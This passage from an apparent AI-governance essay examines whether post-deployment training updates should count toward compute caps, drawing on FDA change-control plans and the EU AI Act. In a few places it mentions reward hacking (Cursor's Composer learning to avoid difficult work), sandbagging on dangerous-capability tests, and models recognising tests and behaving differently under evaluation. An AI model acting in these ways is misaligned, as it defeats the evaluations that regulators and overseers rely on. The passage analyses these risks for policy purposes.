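Small changes can also add up to a large one. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from users who object when it refuses a request. Many of them have legitimate reasons, so training that rewards satisfied users gradually makes the assistant refuse less. Suppose each update in the worked case (the 32-billion-parameter model that its provider trains every five hours) lowers the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage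 points. A test with a thousand prompts couldn't detect that change, but after 1,752 updates, or one year, the rate would be 17.5 points lower.

The reply is that changes don't all go the same way. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the refusal rate, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical net change after a year would be only

0.01 × √1,752 ≈ 0.4 points.

Accumulated updates are therefore dangerous mainly when training keeps pushing the model in one direction, as a reward for satisfying users might. The FLOP count would be the same whether or not this happens, so a regulator would have to compare the current model with the one it originally tested to find out.

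The third reason is that exempting updates would lead developers to move training past the release date. Dwarkesh Patel expects developers to feel pressure to release early even without a cap. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June, and he points out that a company whose models learn from use would lose four months of learning with a delay that long. An exemption would add a legal reason to release early. In the worked case, user sessions supply about 5.3 trillion training tokens a year, roughly enough to bring a model of that size to the Scher draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP on all training.

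A regulator could try to stop developers from relabelling ordinary pre-training as an update by exempting only training on real customers' sessions. However, Patel also expects developers to subsidise customers who let them train on their sessions, especially sessions of difficult and economically important work. A developer could then buy much of the training data it wanted as exempt customer sessions. This argument for counting is the hardest to answer, because it holds even if most updates are harmless.

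### The case against counting them

Many updates are maintenance. A coding assistant trained in January has no information about a software library released in March, and a hiring tool may need retraining on the past year's applications. Treating such updates like the training of a new model seems excessive.

Such maintenance takes so little compute, though, that counting it would rarely matter. Suppose a provider trains the 32-billion-parameter model each year on a billion tokens of new facts, plus a billion replayed tokens to limit forgetting (both figures are assumptions). This takes 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP a year, so reaching the Scher draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would take 260 years. The provider in the worked case uses over 2,600 times as much compute because it wants a better product, and it is fair to count that as training.

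Maintenance isn't always harmless either. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where one AI system estimates surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. A routine update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because the risk scores no longer mean what they did when its makers tested it.

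A stronger objection is that a model that keeps learning will eventually reach any fixed lifetime cap. Supporters of the cap can reply that reaching it stops only the learning. People can keep using the frozen model, and the provider can supply recent facts through its context window. The provider can also train a replacement from scratch, with its total starting at zero. But a replacement trained with 10^24 FLOP would use as much compute as 2,600 years of the maintenance described above, which is a strange result for a rule meant to limit training. And if the original model predates the agreement and exceeds the cap, the provider can't legally train a replacement with as much compute. The objection is a good argument for allowing some updates each year, but it doesn't justify exempting all of them.

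Counting updates may also discourage providers from fixing safety problems. Schnurr similarly argues that if European product rules treat too many changes as major, companies may avoid improving their systems for fear of having to prove compliance again. The compute needed for fixes is unlikely to be the obstacle. If a fix takes 100 million tokens of training, it uses 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP on the 32-billion-parameter model, and the post-training limit allows about 5,200 such fixes. The token figure is an assumption, though AllenAI used about 150 million for one whole stage of Tülu 405B's post-training. The deterrents are waiting for approval and having no allowance left when a fault appears. Providers can also address some faults without training, such as by filtering the model's answers or restoring an earlier version.

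The most basic objection is that the compute used for an update is a poor guide to what the update changed. This matters less if regulators use the count only to decide when to test a model than if they cap the total, because a cap applies whatever the tests find.

### Proposals for regulating models that keep changing

Dwarkesh Patel expects that the period between training and deployment will stop being a meaningful time to test a model. He thinks it would be unwise to settle on a safety regime now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year, and rules designed around release could become counterproductive. If governments want to evaluate models, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections.

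This is sensible advice about how to test models, but once a cap exists, waiting to write rules for updates amounts to exempting them. Patel's own predictions make that risky. He expects the leading models to pull further ahead as more people give them harder work to learn from, so the exempt training could become the most valuable kind.

The interval between inspections matters too. In the worked case, the provider uses about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP in a month and 2.5 × 10^23 in a quarter, so by the time quarterly inspectors arrived, it would have used two and a half times the Scher draft's post-training limit. A regulator could instead inspect every quarter or after every 5 × 10^22 FLOP, whichever comes first. This would mean inspecting the provider in the worked case about every 18 days, and a provider that only did maintenance four times a year.

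Wilf-Townsend is more concerned with what a rule should apply to. Compute thresholds identify the models worth regulating by how much training they received before release. If each user's model then develops differently, there will be at least as many models as users, and the amount of training before release will be a less reliable guide to any of them. He suggests that this could end model-based regulation. Rules aimed at companies might have the same problem, since they often focus on how a company behaves while it is first developing a model.

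Wilf-Townsend also shows how liability could become unclear. Suppose a developer prevents a model from discriminating by race, a software firm adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change but probably understands the model least. Under a cap, responsibility is clearer when the provider hosts the model, because it runs every update on its own computers and can stop any of them. Responsibility is much less clear when users train copies on their own hardware. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to monitor individual copies continuously and warns that this could seriously invade privacy.

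The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four measures, none of which it considers fully developed:

- **Drift bounds.** A deployed model must stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and the regulator tests it again if it moves too far.
- **Update logs.** The provider records what the model learned after release, so that investigators can later work out how its behaviour changed.
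- **Separate parts.** The weights behind safety behaviour stay fixed while other weights learn.
- **Continuous certification.** Regulators monitor the model while it is in use instead of approving it once.

Drift bounds address the right question, but someone has to choose how to measure drift. A limit on how far the weights move would be easy to check, but small changes in weights can have large effects on behaviour. A limit on changes in test results is more relevant, though it only covers what the tests measure. Separating the learning part from the fixed parts helps less than it might seem, because a model's answer depends on all its weights and the learning part could override a fixed one. Under continuous testing, the model may learn from the tests themselves and become good at passing them without becoming safer, a subtler problem acknowledged in the same post.

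The post describes interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, as a longer-term hope. If researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check that those features still worked after each batch of updates. This would take less work than trying thousands of prompts and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods mostly describe a fixed model, and methods for following such features through training are not yet mature.

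Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, want to add other kinds of oversight to the rules on models. They list continual learning among several reasons that tests before release may become less informative. Under their proposal, companies that build especially capable products on top of a model would assess those products themselves. Regulators could also oversee how developers make decisions, for example by requiring a safety team with real authority or by licensing the company. They also propose rules for AI agents, monitoring by cloud providers, and preparations to help society withstand misuse.

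Oversight of companies suits frequent updates particularly well. A regulator can't examine 1,752 checkpoints a year, but it can examine who is allowed to change the reward function and what evidence would make them stop an update. Cursor's experience with Composer, where two flaws in the rewards taught the model to avoid difficult work, suggests that these checks would be worthwhile. Goemans and colleagues recognise that such oversight can turn into box-ticking, favour established companies and fail to cover openly published models. They also accept that the underlying model still limits what later improvements can achieve, so their argument gives a regulator no reason to stop counting the compute used to train that model.

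### A yearly allowance for updates

Under a yearly allowance, later updates would have their own compute limit, separate from the limit on the original training. A model could then keep learning indefinitely, but only slowly. With an allowance of 10^22 FLOP a year (an assumed figure), a provider could train the 32-billion-parameter model on about 52 billion tokens a year. That is ample for maintenance, but only about 1% of what the provider in the worked case uses.

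Unused allowance shouldn't carry over from year to year. If it did, a provider could save it for ten years and then use 10^23 FLOP in one large run. The allowance also shouldn't multiply when a provider forks a model. Otherwise, ten forks could use 10^23 FLOP between them in a single year, and the provider could then merge them. Counting all the forks' training towards the merged model's allowance would prevent this.

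A more serious weakness is that the same compute may achieve more each year. By Scher and colleagues' figures, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third annually. If that rate applied to updates (nobody has shown that it does), five years of allowances would be worth

(1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) × 10^22 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

at the first year's efficiency. An allowance meant for maintenance would have bought as much as a training run above the cap on all training.

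To compensate, the regulator could cut the allowance each year to a third of the previous year's. The total would then never exceed 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, however long the model stayed in service. But by the fifth year the provider could train on only about 640 million tokens, and if algorithms had improved more slowly than expected, that might not be enough to keep the model up to date. A regulator would do better to review the allowance each year against measured algorithmic progress. The Scher draft would also restrict the research behind this progress, which would make a fixed allowance safer if the restriction worked.

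### Exempting safety fixes

Exempting safety fixes sounds easy to justify, but a provider could describe almost any improvement as one. Training a coding assistant to avoid security flaws, for example, also teaches it what security flaws look like. A workable exemption would need conditions such as these:

1. Before training, the provider identifies the fault and supplies a test that the current model fails.
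2. The training data address that fault, apart from replayed data to prevent forgetting.
3. The fix stays within a small compute allowance.
4. Afterwards, the model passes the test and does no better than before on tests of dangerous abilities.

In an emergency, the provider could make the fix first and submit the evidence within a few days. A reserve of 10^21 FLOP a year, 1% of the Scher draft's post-training limit, would cover one fix of 100 million tokens every week for the 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models would need a larger reserve. A provider that abused the whole reserve would still gain much less than from an unlimited exemption, though a small amount of training can still do harm.

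European cybersecurity law is some help with the fourth condition. According to Schnurr, draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts, separates routine software updates from major ones by the risks they create. For example, an update might open new ways to attack the product or make a known risk more likely. A regulator could apply the same test to a safety fix, whatever the provider's reason for making it.

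### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have already faced the problem of products that change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

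- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether software will make it automatically. The list also shows whether all devices will change in the same way or adapt to particular hospitals or patients.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against targets fixed in advance, release the update and inform users.
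- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

Once the FDA has approved the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make any listed change without applying again, provided it follows the protocol. If the retrained model misses its targets, or the manufacturer wants a change outside the plan, the manufacturer will probably need to submit a new application. The agency can seek to seize devices that depart from their plans. It recommends that plans include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use. Plans can cover devices that learn automatically, and the agency suggests setting clear limits on how far their updates may go.

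*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, for example, describes how the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, retrained it under an approved plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). The makers also kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients.

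Comparing each update with fixed targets prevents a long series of small declines from going unnoticed. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for making such comparisons and a trial of it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original model detected 72.3% of cases, and one retrained version detected 70.2%. The retrained version was above both fixed minimums (the system rejects a model below 65% and refers it for clinical review below 66%). The system still referred it for review because its detection rate was 2.1 percentage points below the original's, more than the permitted 1.5. The thresholds were illustrative, but a regulator could use the same two-part test for a language model's refusal rate.

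This precedent is limited, however. Regulators have some experience approving planned retraining, but very little supervising devices that learn continuously. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had approved plans. Afdideh and colleagues write that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation.

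### The EU's rule for systems that continue to learn

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and tools for selecting job applicants. This rule is separate from the act's compute thresholds for general-purpose models. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the act's requirements, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn aren't substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. According to the trade body Leaseurope, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, so no one has experience with this provision yet.

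Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe the changes. They would require a new assessment whenever retraining alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. On a strict reading, this would leave little room for a medical system that learns in order to perform better. Schnurr prefers not to require a new assessment for routine changes, and notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial one. A provider that describes a wide range of possible changes at the start will need fewer assessments later.

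Schnurr suggests that regulators periodically consider whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification, so that small changes don't gradually undermine the rule. He acknowledges that this would add to companies' compliance work. But it would also close the gap in California's law, which lets a developer compare each checkpoint only with the previous one.

### Why a cap is different

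Cursor tests each checkpoint before deploying it, so its training cycle already resembles an FDA modification protocol. A regulator could approve that cycle in advance and require a new application whenever the company changed its reward function or data sources. But the FDA's approach would be hard to apply to a cap on general-purpose models.

A medical device has a stated purpose, and its makers know what counts as success, whereas a general-purpose model may help with both homework and laboratory work. Schnurr observes that systems built on such models usually lack an initial assessment that defines their purpose, so there is no baseline for judging a change. A regulator could create a baseline by testing for dangers such as hacking and weapons knowledge, but the tests would cover only the dangers that somebody had thought of.

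Medical regulators also want the product to improve, and the FDA accepts changes intended to maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness. A cap is meant to limit improvement, so a regulator would have to require that a model do no better than before on certain dangerous tasks. That requirement is much easier to cheat, because a capable language model could refuse or answer badly on purpose, while a diagnostic model can't pretend to detect a disease it can't recognise. A language model might even learn to do this without its provider's knowledge, since the Oxford post warns that a model could come to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them.

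A change plan also sets no limit on compute. A provider could stay within its approved range for years while using far more training compute than the cap allows. Pre-approval could replace the separate approval of each update, but the regulator would still need a count of the compute used.

### The options under a total halt and under a high cap

Exemptions for updates are both most useful and most dangerous under a total halt, meaning a ban on any further training of the most capable models. With no replacements coming, people would keep using the existing models for years, and those models would increasingly need maintenance and safety fixes. But exempting all updates would undermine the halt. The provider in the worked case could continue using 10^24 FLOP a year on updates, a third of its original training compute.

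The Scher draft stops short of a total halt, because it leaves each older model 10^23 FLOP of post-training. The maintenance described above and a weekly safety fix together take about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP a year for the 32-billion-parameter model, so the allowance would last about 72 years if the provider trained it no further. For a model with ten times as many active parameters, it would last about seven years. For providers that want only to keep a model safe and current, quick approval may matter more than a larger allowance.

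A high cap creates a different problem. Suppose the limit is 10^27 FLOP and, as in the worked case, a provider's updates each year take a third of the compute used for the original training. If the original training used a fraction f of the cap, the model reaches the cap after

3 × (1/f − 1) years.

A model that starts at half the cap reaches it in three years, and one that starts at a tenth takes 27. The model in the worked case would take about a thousand years. Counting updates would therefore affect only developers already near the cap, who also have the most to gain from an exemption.

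| Option | Under a total halt | Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Count every update towards a lifetime total | Bans all updates, including safety fixes | Affects only models that start fairly near the cap |
| Exempt all updates | Allows so much training that the halt largely fails | Lets developers at the cap continue indefinitely |
| Yearly allowance | Permits maintenance, with a risk of slow growth in capability | Useful mainly for models that have reached the cap |
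| Exempt defined safety fixes | Badly needed, within a small compute reserve | Rarely needed until a model reaches the cap |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | Speeds up maintenance, but relies on tests that can detect hidden gains | Reduces paperwork for frequent updates |
| Inspect monthly or quarterly | Can check permitted updates, but can't replace the ban | The main safeguard for most models, because the cap seldom affects them |
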